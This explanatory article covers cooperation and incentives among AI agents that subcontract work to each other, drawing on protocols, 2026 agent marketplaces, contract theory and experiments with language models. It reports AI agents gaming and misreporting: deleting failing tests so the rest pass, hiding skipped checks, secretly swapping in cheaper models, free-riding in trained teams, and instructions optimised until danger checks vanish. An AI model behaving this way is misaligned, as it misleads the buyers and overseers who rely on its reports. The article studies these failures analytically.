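# Cooperation among AI agents that subcontract work to one another

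## What is subcontracting among AI agents, and where does it happen?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It reads files, searches the web, runs code and chooses its next step based on the results. An agent subcontracts when it accepts a task, passes part of it to another agent and relies on the result. Builders and law firms have long subcontracted work, and economists have studied the problems that arise, such as suppliers cutting corners that customers cannot see or customers finding pretexts not to pay. AI agents face the same problems under unusual conditions. A supplier may exist for ten minutes, run in a thousand copies, or be hired by another supplier whose customer doesn't know it exists.

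### One job and its roles

Suppose a company sells concert tickets online, and its checkout program charges tax twice on some refunded orders. An employee tells the company's coding agent to fix the fault by evening. The job requires research (how tax applies to refunds, and whether other users of the same payment library have had the same problem), a change to the code, and tests that the change works and breaks nothing else. The coding agent changes the code itself and gives the research to one agent and the tests to another. The testing agent then finds that it needs a few thousand realistic fake orders, and asks a fourth agent to create them.

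The ticket company is the coding agent's deployer, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and on whose behalf it acts. The coding agent is a buyer, because it hands out work and pays for it or relies on it, and the testing agent is its subcontractor. These terms describe an agent's role in one piece of work, so the testing agent is also a buyer when it has the data agent make the fake orders. The three agents form a delegation chain, in which each agent passes part of its task to the next. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory, so two agents in the chain may be instances of the same model.

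The coding agent could have had its tests done in other ways. It could have called a tool, such as an ordinary test program that runs the same checks every time. Such a program may contain bugs, but it can't withhold effort. The agent could also have started a temporary sub-agent, a fresh instance under the same deployer that receives instructions, delivers its result and ends. Or it could have paid an agent run by another deployer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing over authority and responsibility along with a task, lists similar options. An agent can do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose capabilities it knows fully, use an outside agent it has come to trust, or try one it doesn't know. Each option has a different cost and level of confidence. The paper takes this comparison from transaction cost economics, which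 explains why firms exist by comparing the cost of delegating work to insiders with the cost of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them.

When a single deployer runs all the agents, nobody profits from careless tests. The ticket company pays for both the coding agent and the sub-agent, and it bears the loss if refunds go wrong. A sub-agent can still misbehave. Tomašev and colleagues point to reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how its designers measure success. For example, a sub-agent might delete a failing test so that all the remaining tests pass. This is a fault of training or instruction, and the deployer has every reason to fix it.

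Hiring an outside agent brings in a second deployer with its own financial interests. The testing agent's owner keeps the fee and pays for the computing time, so each check the agent skips saves the owner money, while the ticket company carries the risk. This matters even if the agent doesn't care about money, because its owner chooses the model, writes the instructions and sets the computing budget. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates to another whose motives differ from its own. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change in open markets, where agents act for different people and organisations whose objectives the buyer does not know. Conflicts of interest are therefore sharpest when work passes from one deployer to another.

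### The Contract Net Protocol

Engineers worked out how programs could subcontract work to one another long before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) described a set of messages for a network of processors, called nodes, with no central controller or shared memory. Its worked example is a simulation in which sensors and processors spread over a wide area build a live map of vehicle traffic. The processing nodes have no sensors, so they need signal data from the sensor nodes, which have little processing power. Smith called the node that assigns a task the manager and the node that carries it out the contractor. A contract forms in four steps.

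1. Announcement. The manager sends out a message with a short description of the task, the conditions that a bidder must meet (in the traffic example, owning a sensor and standing in a given area), the facts that a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Bid. Each node ranks the announcements that it has received. An idle node then bids on the one that suits it best, and describes its relevant capabilities in the bid. The sensor nodes in the simulation preferred the nearest manager and sent their position and a list of their sensors.
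3. Award. The manager ranks the bids and can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory one arrives. If the deadline passes without one, it may take the best bid on hand, wait, or announce the task again.
4. Report. The contractor sends interim reports or a final report with the result. The manager can also terminate the contract early, and the contractor then stops its own outstanding subcontracts too.

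A contractor may split its task and announce the parts, becoming a manager itself, so chains of delegation were possible from the start.

The protocol depends on honesty, though Smith did not list it among his assumptions. A manager chooses among bidders based on what they report about themselves, and the basic messages include neither a price nor a penalty for poor work. Bids are binding, and a node that wins several contracts at once queues them, but only its own programming makes it honor them. This design was reasonable for nodes that serve one shared problem. Smith wrote that they cooperate because no single node has enough information to solve it. He planned for breakdowns, in which the manager notices that a contractor has failed and gives the contract to another node. But the manager would see no sign of failure if a contractor did half the work and reported it as finished.

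When agents have separate owners, a selfish contractor does best by bidding on everything and then carrying out only the most profitable awards. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol with a commitment cost, fixed beforehand, which a contractor pays if it cannot do what it took on. The charge applies only to open default, so a contractor that delivers shoddy work on time pays nothing.

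### Protocols and marketplaces in 2026

Current agent protocols split hiring into layers. Google's A2A and similar protocols define how agents discover one another and exchange messages, but they don't cover payment or proof that the work was done. Several groups are trying to add these. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts one proposal from September 2026. IETF's *VCAP* (2026) would add a settlement layer in which a marketplace holds the buyer's money in escrow, independent software checks the delivered work, and the money goes to the subcontractor or back to the buyer depending on the result. VCAP is an individual's working draft and has no standing as a standard.

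A rival design comes from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which programs can hold and release money. In the February draft of *ERC-8183*, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) define a job with a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client puts the budget into escrow, the provider submits work, and only the evaluator can mark the job as complete. A later copy of the draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8183*, spells out what happens at each stage and allows the client to act as evaluator where no third party is available. A client in that role can receive good work, reject it and collect a refund. It can also get its money back by not responding, because after the deadline anyone can trigger a refund on work that the evaluator has not yet accepted. Escrow of this kind ensures that the client has the money to pay, but gives the provider little protection if the client is dishonest.

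The most ambitious public launch so far is by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. HODL FM's *OKX unveils Agent Payments Protocol* reports that the first piece, a protocol meant to cover quoting, negotiation, escrow, metering, settlement and disputes, launched on 29 April 2026. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* gives an example similar to the ticket company's, in which an agent hires a specialised agent for a research task, money goes into escrow, and the protocol releases it once the result passes verification. But the same announcement lists escrow and dispute resolution as "coming soon". Blockport's *OKX launches Agent Payments Protocol for AI payments* lists one-time payments, batch payments and messaging between agents as the parts that worked.

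On 30 June 2026 OKX opened a beta version of its marketplace for AI agents, OKX AI. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list agents with their services and prices, and agents post work and look for a supplier. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the dollar, either through escrow for complex work or instantly per call for standard services. Each agent has one persistent identity, under which it builds a reputation across all jobs, whatever their size or payment method. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names GenLayer, a decentralised network, as the partner that provides the system for resolving disputes.

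It is unclear how much of this worked on the first day. In early June, OKX's *Co-authoring ERC-8183, the open standard for agent commerce* already described the company's protocol as a production system that covers escrow and dispute handling. The Block's account of the launch also describes escrow as operating, but it quotes OKX's announcement, so both descriptions come from the company. Neither reports a completed escrow payment or a settled dispute.

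Evidence of demand is thinner still. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, reports a private trial with fifty early service firms and a forecast by OKX's marketing chief that commerce among agents could reach a trillion dollars within five years, but neither figure measures use. In July OKX offered 100,000 dollars in prizes for new services, and more than 500 participants signed up. HackQuest's *OKX.AI Genesis Hackathon* describes the purpose as bringing in the first wave of providers, so the campaign is evidence of supply, though customers may well follow. Two of the early services, as The Paypers describes them, are a security check on a crypto wallet or token and a feed of market data at a price per query. Both look more like paid tools than like subcontractors that can choose how hard to work.

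The largest usage figure in this area is for payments. Blockport reports Coinbase's own count of more than 100 million transactions, and a volume of nearly 600 million dollars a year, through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a service on request. Agents use it to buy services such as cloud computing. Machine payments therefore run at scale, but the count doesn't measure how often one deployer's agent hires another's for work that takes judgement. On other marketplaces, the buyers are people. On Agentalent.ai, which the software company monday.com launched in March 2026, firms choose the agents, and TechRadar's *AI's got Talent* found it unclear how rigorous the entry checks are.

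In established practice, AI agents subcontract to sub-agents run by the same deployer. Tomašev and colleagues describe current systems that divide work among specialised sub-agents as a small-scale form of delegation that is hard-coded and tightly constrained. Open hiring between agents with no prior relationship has infrastructure and launch partners, but neither The Block nor Ramesh reports how many jobs have been completed.

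### Where buyer and subcontractor can fail each other

Suppose the ticket company's agent (the buyer) offers an outside testing agent 10 dollars to run tests. Careful tests are worth 20 dollars to the company and cost the testing agent 4 dollars in computing. Careless tests are worth 2 dollars and cost 1. The buyer can also get away with not paying, for instance by disputing the work on a pretext. The table gives each side's gain in dollars, with the buyer's first.

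| | Buyer pays | Buyer refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Careful tests | 10, 6 | 20, −4 |
| Careless tests | −8, 9 | 2, −1 |

The subcontractor makes 3 dollars more by working carelessly, and the buyer makes 10 dollars more by not paying, regardless of what the other does. If both do this, the buyer gains 2 dollars and the subcontractor loses 1, when they could have gained 10 and 6. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. Cooperation means giving up the immediate gain from cheating and doing what leaves both better off, here careful work and fair payment. A subcontractor that foresees the outcome declines the job, so the harm is often that the work doesn't get done.

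Moral hazard is the temptation to cut effort when the other side cannot see it. The testing agent truthfully reports that all tests passed but omits that it tried only ordinary purchases and no refunds. The buyer cannot tell this result from one that took an hour of careful work. The severity of the problem depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast work that a buyer can verify easily, such as a mathematical proof, with open-ended research, where the buyer needs either extensive oversight or a supplier it already trusts. In the ticket company's job, the research on tax rules is harder to check than the code.

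Adverse selection causes harm when buyers cannot judge quality before agreeing to a contract. Suppose half the testing agents on a market are strong, with work worth 12 dollars, and half are weak, with work worth 2 dollars. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, 7 dollars. If a strong agent's work costs its deployer 9 dollars, the deployer withdraws it from the market. Only weak agents remain, and buyers who work this out will offer no more than 2 dollars. The market can lose its strong agents this way even if every agent does its honest best.

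An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some possible events without a rule. The testing agent agrees to test the checkout program for 10 dollars, then discovers that the fault lies in the payment library, which would take five times the work to test. The agreement does not cover this. The agent can stop and demand more money when the evening deadline is close, or finish the literal task and keep quiet about the library. The buyer can insist that the library was always part of the job. Careful drafting reduces the number of such surprises, but nobody can anticipate all of them in work like research, where the purpose is to find out something unknown.

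### Short-lived, unseen and replaced agents

Human subcontractors face all these problems and often cope, largely because they expect to be in business under the same name next year. Three features of AI agents weaken that expectation.

An agent may be short-lived. The testing agent's instance ends when it delivers its work, and any memory of the job is lost. The continuation probability matters here, meaning the chance that an agent gets another job in which its present conduct can matter. That chance may be zero for the instance, but its deployer continues to exist and can lose customers if they connect the bad work to the deployer.

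The ticket company's agent may not see the agent that made the fake orders, because it receives only the testing agent's report. If the fake orders contained no refunds in foreign currency, the fault may surface weeks later, and the testing agent will take the blame if anyone does. This lowers the detection probability, which is the chance that somebody notices careless work and traces it to the agent that did it.

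After the testing agent has built a record of forty good jobs, its deployer may put a cheaper model behind the same name. An agent with forty bad jobs can also return under a new name. In both cases, reputation, meaning information about past conduct that later partners can see and act on, no longer matches the agent being hired. A persistent identity like the one OKX offers keeps the record in one place, but it doesn't prove that the model is still the same. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines public registries meant to help an agent judge an unknown counterpart.

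The conditions can occur separately. A buyer may not see a well-known agent that has run for a year if it works through another supplier, but may see all the work of an agent that exists for only one job.

Bad results alone do not show that an agent failed to cooperate, because they can also come from failures of skill or coordination. Suppose the company's fix goes live and refunds still come out wrong. The testing agent may have known how to test refunds but skipped the tests to save its owner money, which is a failure to cooperate. It may have tried but misunderstood the tax rules, which is a failure of skill. Or every agent may have done its own work well but under different assumptions, with the coder using version 5 of the payment library and the tester using version 4, which is a failure of coordination. According to Tomašev and colleagues, failures of skill and coordination can arise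 when a capable agent overestimates the agent it delegates to, or when small misreadings of the original intent pass down a chain of agents that each comply without question.

The right remedy for bad work depends on its cause. Higher pay for verified results, or a real chance of inspection, should improve the work of an agent that was holding back, but will do little for one that cannot do the task. Two agents using different library versions need a shared specification. Some failures have more than one cause. For example, a weak agent might win a job writing tests by falsely claiming to be an expert in tax software, then write bad tests because it lacks the skill.

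## Why would a subcontractor do careful work?

A subcontractor that could save money by doing careless work has a financial reason to be careful only if carelessness may cost it more later than it saves now. Suppose the ticket company's agent pays the testing agent its 10 dollars in advance. Careful tests cost the testing agent 4 dollars in computing and careless ones cost 1 dollar, so on a single job where carelessness has no consequences, it keeps 3 dollars more by being careless.

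### The value of the next job

Now the buyer may come back with more work. After each job, another follows with probability d, the continuation probability. If the agent was careless, there is a probability q, the detection probability, that the buyer notices, traces the fault to the agent, and never hires it again.

An agent that always takes care earns 6 dollars a job. It can expect d + d² + d³ + … further jobs, which adds up to d/(1 − d), so its future with this buyer is worth 6d/(1 − d) dollars. One careless job puts that sum at risk with probability q. Careful work therefore pays if

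6dq/(1 − d) ≥ 3, which is the same as d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q).

If the buyer catches every careless job (q = 1), d must be at least 1/3, or half a further job on average. If the buyer catches one careless job in ten (q = 0.1), d must be at least about 0.83, or five further jobs on average. The threshold is the same whether the agent plans to be careless once or every time.

The price matters as much as the two probabilities, because the agent can only lose profit it would otherwise have made. At a price of 4 dollars, it would make no profit on future jobs, so the prospect of repeat business would give it no reason to be careful. If d is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the buyer would have to pay 34 dollars a job to make care worthwhile, for tests worth 20 dollars. Economists call pay above the going rate an efficiency wage when it is meant to make the job worth keeping. If competition in a marketplace drives prices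 down to the cost of computing, agents lose this reason to work carefully.

Honest mistakes by the buyer also weaken the incentive. Suppose the buyer wrongly blames a careful agent with probability f, perhaps because two agents used different versions of the payment library. The threshold then becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + 2q − 3f). With q = 0.5, a false alarm rate of one in ten raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.59. It rises because a careful agent may lose its future jobs anyway, which makes those jobs worth less to it and makes care less effective at keeping them.

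Dismissal is the harshest response available, and a buyer may do better with a milder one. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a long relationship in which the agent is biased toward one action and must spend effort to learn a fact before it acts. The buyer can pay to verify, give the agent less work, or end the relationship. In this setting, giving the agent less work is useful even when verification is cheap.

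All this assumes that the agent never knows which job will be its last, which is false for an agent with a fixed lifetime.

### When the buyer pays afterwards

Paying after delivery instead of in advance shifts the risk from the buyer to the subcontractor, which may not be paid. The ticket company gains 10 dollars from careful tests if it pays the bill and 20 if it doesn't. The subcontractor will always notice a missing payment. If it then refuses all further work for the ticket company, paying is worthwhile for the company when 10d/(1 − d) ≥ 10, or d ≥ 1/2. For any price p up to 20 dollars, the condition is d ≥ p/20.

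A higher price therefore gives the subcontractor more to lose by being careless, but it also gives the buyer more to gain by not paying and less to gain from the next job. With q = 0.1 and a price of 10 dollars, the subcontractor needs a d of at least 0.83, while the buyer needs only 0.5. At about 14.70 dollars, both need 0.74. If d is below 0.74, no price keeps both sides honest.

Whether the buyer has reason to pay also depends on how easily it can replace the subcontractor. If a dozen equally good testing agents are for hire, and the others don't learn about the unpaid bill, the buyer loses nothing by cheating one of them.

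Economists call an agreement a relational contract when both sides keep it because they value future dealings with each other. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe such contracts as informal agreements and norms that nobody can formally enforce. The parties don't need to foresee every contingency, so these contracts suit work such as research. But relational contracts between people usually rely on payment, whereas developers typically train AI agents to pursue narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served. Hadfield and Koh ask what form of money or record-keeping could serve the same purpose among AI agents.

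### A chain judged by its final result

Tracing a fault is hardest when the buyer sees only the final result of a long chain of subcontractors. Suppose five agents each contribute one step to the refund fix, and each step works 95% of the time if the agent takes care. The whole fix then works 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten agents, it works only 60% of the time, even if every agent takes care.

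Suppose carelessness saves an agent 3 dollars, as before, and lowers its own step's chance of working to 0.5. The buyer can't see the steps, so it pays each agent a bonus if the final result is right and nothing otherwise. In the five-agent chain, one agent's care raises the chance of overall success by 36.7 percentage points, from about 41% to 77%. The bonus has to be at least 3/0.367, or about 8.2 dollars, to make up for the cost of care. In the ten-agent chain, one agent's care adds only 28.4 points, so the bonus has to be at least about 10.6 dollars.

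| | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if all take care | 77% | 60% |
| Bonus that keeps an agent careful | $8.19 | $10.58 |
| Average bonus received per job | $6.33 | $6.33 |
| Bonus needed if one other agent is careless | $15.55 | $20.10 |

Bonuses in the longer chain are larger but less frequent, so the average pay is the same in both chains. The longer chain is riskier, but that doesn't matter to risk-neutral agents, which care only about average pay. A small deployer that must pay for its computing before any bonus arrives may well care about the risk too.

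The 8.2-dollar bonus works only as long as every agent expects the others to take care. If one agent is careless, a second agent who takes care raises the chance of success by only 19.3 percentage points, which adds 1.58 dollars to its expected bonus but costs it 3 dollars. The second agent therefore does better by being careless too, and the other three then have even less reason to take care. The same bonus thus supports two stable outcomes: all five agents take care, or none do and the fix works 3% of the time. A strong enough suspicion that a colleague is careless is enough to move the chain from the first outcome to the second.

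Hidden subcontracting causes a similar problem. A buyer that believes it has hired a chain of five agents may offer each a bonus of 8.2 dollars when the chain actually has ten. An agent that knows the true length raises its expected bonus by only 2.32 dollars by working carefully, so it won't, even if it trusts all the others to be careful.

The buyer could instead pay everyone 10 dollars in advance and drop the entire chain after any failure. This threat is weak because longer chains fail more often even when everyone has been careful, so the false alarm rate f rises along with q. The required continuation probability is 0.66 for five agents and 0.86 for ten.

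### Hidden action in multi-hop routing

This problem also arises in computer networks. A data packet crosses the internet through routers with different owners. Each owner bears the cost of forwarding it, and the sender sees only whether it arrived. In *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing*, Feldman, Chuang and colleagues (2005) asked what contracts would make every router do its part. They assumed risk-neutral routers with two levels of effort, a final outcome that everyone can observe, and a guarantor that enforces payment. In their first model, the sender also knows the path and each router's costs. A router either forwards a packet or drops it, and forwarded packets sometimes still get lost.

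The cheapest contract that works pays each router a bonus if the packet arrives and nothing if it doesn't. The bonus grows with the number of hops still ahead, since an early router can forward the packet and still go unpaid because it is lost later. If forwarding costs 4 dollars and each hop loses 5% of packets, the last of five routers needs a bonus of 4.21 dollars and the first needs 5.17. On average, each router's pay just covers its cost. The sender can pay that little because a router that drops the packet has no chance of a bonus.

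The second model is closer to the refund fix, because the packet may arrive even if a router gives it low priority. Each router therefore has a reason to make less effort and rely on the others. To counter this, the optimal contract includes a fine when the packet fails to arrive. Feldman and colleagues proved that if the sender can't impose fines, it must pay each router more than its cost. In the refund chain, for example, an agent that takes care spends 4 dollars and collects 6.33 on average. If the buyer could charge each agent 2.33 dollars after a failure and pay 5.85 after a success, its average income would fall to exactly 4. A deposit is one way to make such a fine collectable.

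Delivery can succeed even if some routers are careless, so the sender may also prefer to pay only some of them for high effort. It is then cheapest to pay the routers closest to the destination. *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (2014) treats the routing problem as one case of the general question of which agents to reward, and by how much, when their hidden actions combine into one outcome.

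Feldman and colleagues found that a sender's expected payment stays the same even if it can monitor each hop for free. In the refund chain, an agent rewarded only for its own step needs a bonus of 6.67 dollars and receives it 95% of the time, so the expected payment is again 6.33 dollars. Monitoring does make careful work each agent's best choice whatever the others do. Without it, careful work is only a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, so an agent that suspects the others of carelessness may become careless too. Preventing this would have to justify any money spent on monitoring.

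Feldman and colleagues also compared two ways to pay the routers. The sender can contract with every router, or it can pay the first, which pays the second, and so on. If everyone knows the routers' costs, the sender pays the same either way. No router underpays the next, because the next would then drop the packet and nobody would earn a bonus. The sender still needs to know how many routers there are and what each one's work costs, which a buyer at the top of a chain of AI agents often won't know.

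When routers' costs are private, the sender has to promise each router more than its true cost to learn what that cost is. A router in the middle knows that the next one will accept anything above cost, so it can pass on less than the promised amount and keep the rest. Routers that foresee this may stop reporting their costs truthfully. Feldman and colleagues left open whether payment down the line can work at all in this case. In a delegation chain, the testing agent is in the same position as the middle router when it hires the data agent with the ticket company's money.

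### Moral hazard in teams

In the refund chain, the buyer pays 41 dollars when the fix works and nothing when it fails. Agents that worked for themselves and divided their income could not arrange this. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that such a partnership has a free-rider problem that no division of the income can solve.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof for a team of two or more agents. Nobody can observe another's effort, only the team's total output. That output does not depend on luck, and it rises with each agent's effort at a rate that never increases. Each agent cares about its pay minus the cost of its effort. A sharing rule sets how much each agent gets at every level of output, and it must hand out exactly what the team produced. Under these assumptions, no sharing rule makes the most efficient levels of effort an equilibrium, even if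 it fines some agents or changes abruptly at a target.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with three agents. At the efficient level, the last dollar's worth of effort by any agent adds about one dollar of output, since otherwise more effort or less would be better. An agent that skips this last bit of effort saves a dollar, so its pay has to fall by at least a dollar to deter it. Nobody knows which agent slackened, so each agent's pay has to fall by that much. But output has dropped by only one dollar, and the rule requires the agents to share everything that remains, so their total pay can't fall by three dollars. At least one agent therefore profits from slackening.

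The team can avoid this problem by letting an outsider keep some of the money. Suppose efficient work costs each of the three agents 4 dollars and together they produce 20. The outsider pays each agent 5 dollars if output reaches 20 and nothing if it falls short, and keeps the rest. Each agent then clears 1 dollar by doing its full share and nothing by doing less. Holmstrom saw this as a reason for having an owner. Firms that partly separate ownership from labour can use such schemes, which gives them an advantage over partnerships that divide all their output among the workers.

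The owner, however, gains if output falls just short of the 20-dollar target. At 19 dollars it owes the agents nothing and keeps all 19, while at 20 it keeps only 5. It therefore has a reason to cause a shortfall or claim one, like the buyer that disputes good work to avoid paying.

The scheme is also less effective when agents are risk-averse. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, points out that paying out less than the whole output then no longer guarantees efficient effort. But risk aversion allows another solution, which he calls a "massacre" contract. When the result is poor, it punishes every agent but one and keeps the money inside the team. It can produce efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that pays out the full output.

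Agents may also know things about themselves that the owner doesn't. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of professional cycling, where each rider knows better than the manager how strong he is that day. When only effort is hidden, an owner who can reward and punish the whole team is a simple solution. But a cycling team also has to find out whom to support, and a coding agent that hands out work similarly needs to know which of its subcontractors can handle tax rules.

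### What counts as a gain for an AI agent

The calculations so far are in dollars, but it isn't obvious that dollars matter to a program. Hadfield and Koh note that most people dislike work, but designers can in principle give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk. They add that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising, since training shapes an agent's goals in ways nobody can fully inspect.

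The clearest gain is the deployer's profit, since the testing agent's deployer keeps the 3 dollars saved by careless tests, whatever the agent's goals are. The deployer can save this money without telling the agent to be careless, by choosing a cheaper model or capping the agent's tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes and the deployer pays for.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026) treat this choice as a contract problem in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. A subcontractor secretly picks a model and a token budget. The quality of its work rises with the tokens spent, steeply at first and then more slowly, toward a ceiling that depends on the model. The buyer sees the quality and pays the subcontractor a fixed share of its value. Below a threshold share, the subcontractor spends no tokens, because even the first one costs more than it earns.

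Under the formula, the buyer's best offer is the square root of the model's threshold. If the threshold is 4%, the best offer is 20%, and the subcontractor then delivers 80% of the quality the model could reach. An offer of 40% would raise this to 90%, but the buyer would keep less after paying. Even a buyer that understands the situation perfectly will therefore settle for work below the model's best.

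If the subcontractor can choose between a cheap model and a strong one, it usually stays with the cheap one until its share passes a second, higher threshold, then switches at once. A buyer that offers slightly too little can therefore get a weaker model rather than slightly less effort from a strong one. But if the strong model needs so few tokens to do well that its threshold is lower despite its higher price per token, the subcontractor never uses the cheap one.

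Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of openly available models, using mathematics problems and a broad set of exam questions. They then had simple learning algorithms play both sides, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted contracts and choices. This supports the arithmetic, but the algorithms are designed to pursue payoffs, so the result may not show how a language model would behave. The theory also assumes that the buyer observes quality, whereas the ticket company may notice only one bad test in ten.

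Charging per token, a common practice, creates worse incentives. Sreenivas and Larson observe that a subcontractor paid this way gains by being verbose, overthinking simple problems, or secretly running a cheaper model than the buyer expects.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to test whether language models respond to payoffs. An agent can either answer its own question for a reward or spend points to uncover a danger in another agent's task. In the version that isolates the incentive, a script controls the partner, and the instructions state the payoffs. If uncovering the danger takes 0.10 points, the agent gives up 0.45 points by helping, because it also forgoes 0.35 points from its own question. Helping produces a team benefit of 1 point, of which the agent receives only a share. With a 40% share, it gets back 0.40 points, so it loses by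 helping even though the team gains.

Three models followed their own payoff closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point, and always did when it was just above. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 began to help most of the time near the predicted point. But Opus also helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lost it points, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so in 97.9%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

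That generosity depended on the setting. In the full game, where the partner was also a model and the agents had to pass on warnings themselves, Fable 5 chose to uncover the danger 55.6% of the time when there was no fee, and 5.6% of the time when the fee was 0.15 points. The payoffs were points in a prompt, so the experiment measures how models respond to a stated incentive and provides little evidence about whether they care about their owner's computing bill. It does suggest that a model's character can matter as much as the contract. A profit-seeking owner could choose a model that follows the stated payoff.

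Training can also create an unintended incentive to do less work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined a system in which one agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries it out. Training rewarded only the final answer. The second agent gradually stopped contributing, and often sent back blanks or copied what the planner had written. To measure each agent's contribution, the researchers blocked the model's attention to that agent's message and checked how much the next message changed.

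They traced part of the cause to a term in the training formula that divides the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. When two conversations earned the same reward, the shorter one usually had the stronger effect on the model, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. The term thus acted like a penalty on each extra turn of effort, although nobody had set one. Removing it reduced the laziness but did not end it. The harm to accuracy is less certain, because the score on a set of 500 problems went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of three problems.

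Malenfant found a related effect with a program that rewrites an agent's instructions to raise the game's score. With the rewritten instructions, the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the model almost stopped paying to uncover dangers. The instructions relied on a pattern in the game, in which the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. Optimising for the final result had nearly eliminated the check for dangers, and the loss did not show in the score until the game changed.

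The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free riding among the recurring failures of systems that train several agents on a shared reward. It also describes a coordinating agent that starts sub-agents that do nothing useful, because its training rewards it for working in parallel.

A developer that trains the whole team has a remedy that Holmstrom's partners lack. Training rewards are just numbers, so they don't have to add up to what the team produced. *Everyone Contributes!* (2025) uses this freedom to design rewards for agents that act one after another. Each agent loses some reward for the effort it contributes, but receives a bonus that depends on what the agents have contributed so far. If the task fails, every agent is penalized. In the theoretical equilibrium, every agent contributes. But when the agents belong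 to different deployers, no single developer sets all their rewards, and each deployer can train its own agent to keep costs down.

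## Does cooperation survive when agents are short-lived?

A subcontractor that knows which job is its last has nothing to lose by doing that job carelessly. Suppose the testing agent and the ticket company both know that the agent will shut down after ten jobs. On the tenth, the agent saves 3 dollars by being careless and loses no future work. This also undermines care on the earlier jobs, because the agent's reason to be careful on each one depends on the jobs that follow.

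### A known last job

The buyer can foresee that the agent will write the tenth set of tests carelessly. It would be paying 10 dollars for work worth 2, so it doesn't hire the agent for that job. The agent can foresee this too, so the ninth job is in practice its last, and it has no reason to be careful there either. The buyer therefore withholds the ninth job as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, rules out the eighth job, the seventh and eventually the first.

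The textbook version of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating is called defecting. According to *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), if players repeat this game a fixed number of times, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. The paper also shows that a group can escape this result by expelling defectors, even though the remaining members may be worse off in a smaller group.

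Backward induction also requires the buyer to be certain that the agent is selfish. Suppose there are only two jobs, paid in advance, and the buyer thinks the agent may be one that always takes care. Careful tests are worth 20 dollars to the buyer and careless ones 2, so hiring for the last job is worthwhile if the buyer thinks the agent is at least 44% likely to be careful. A selfish agent can then profit by imitating a careful one. If it takes care on the first job but not the second, it earns 6 + 9 = 15 dollars. If it is careless on the first and the buyer notices, it isn't hired again and earns only 9. Imitation is worthwhile as long as the buyer notices at least one careless job in three. This matters for language models because some cooperate even when it lowers their own payoff, as Fable 5 did in Malenfant's game.

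The unravelling also stops when the number of jobs is uncertain. If another job follows each one with probability 0.9, the agent still does ten jobs on average, but it never knows that a job is its last. That probability is above the 0.83 needed to make careful work worthwhile even when the buyer catches only one careless job in ten.

Uncertainty about when the game ends makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* considers neither random end dates nor infinite repetition a satisfactory solution, because under the folk theorem such games have a great many equilibria. In one of them, the buyer never hires and the agent would always be careless if hired, and neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

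### What models do as the end approaches

Language models don't fully follow backward induction. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, told groups of three agents that they would play exactly ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round an agent could keep 10 points or put them in a pool, which the game multiplied and split equally. With a multiplier of 2, a contributor got back only 6.67 of its own 10 points, so an agent always earned more by keeping them. Backward induction predicts no contributions, but 40 to 60% of the agents contributed at the start. Contributions then fell, and by the last rounds the agents had converged on keeping their points.

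This is weak evidence that the known ending caused the decline. Contributions began to fall in the early rounds, especially when the instructions were in Vietnamese, and Huynh and colleagues did not test an uncertain ending for comparison. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all superseded long ago, and each setting had only six to ten runs.

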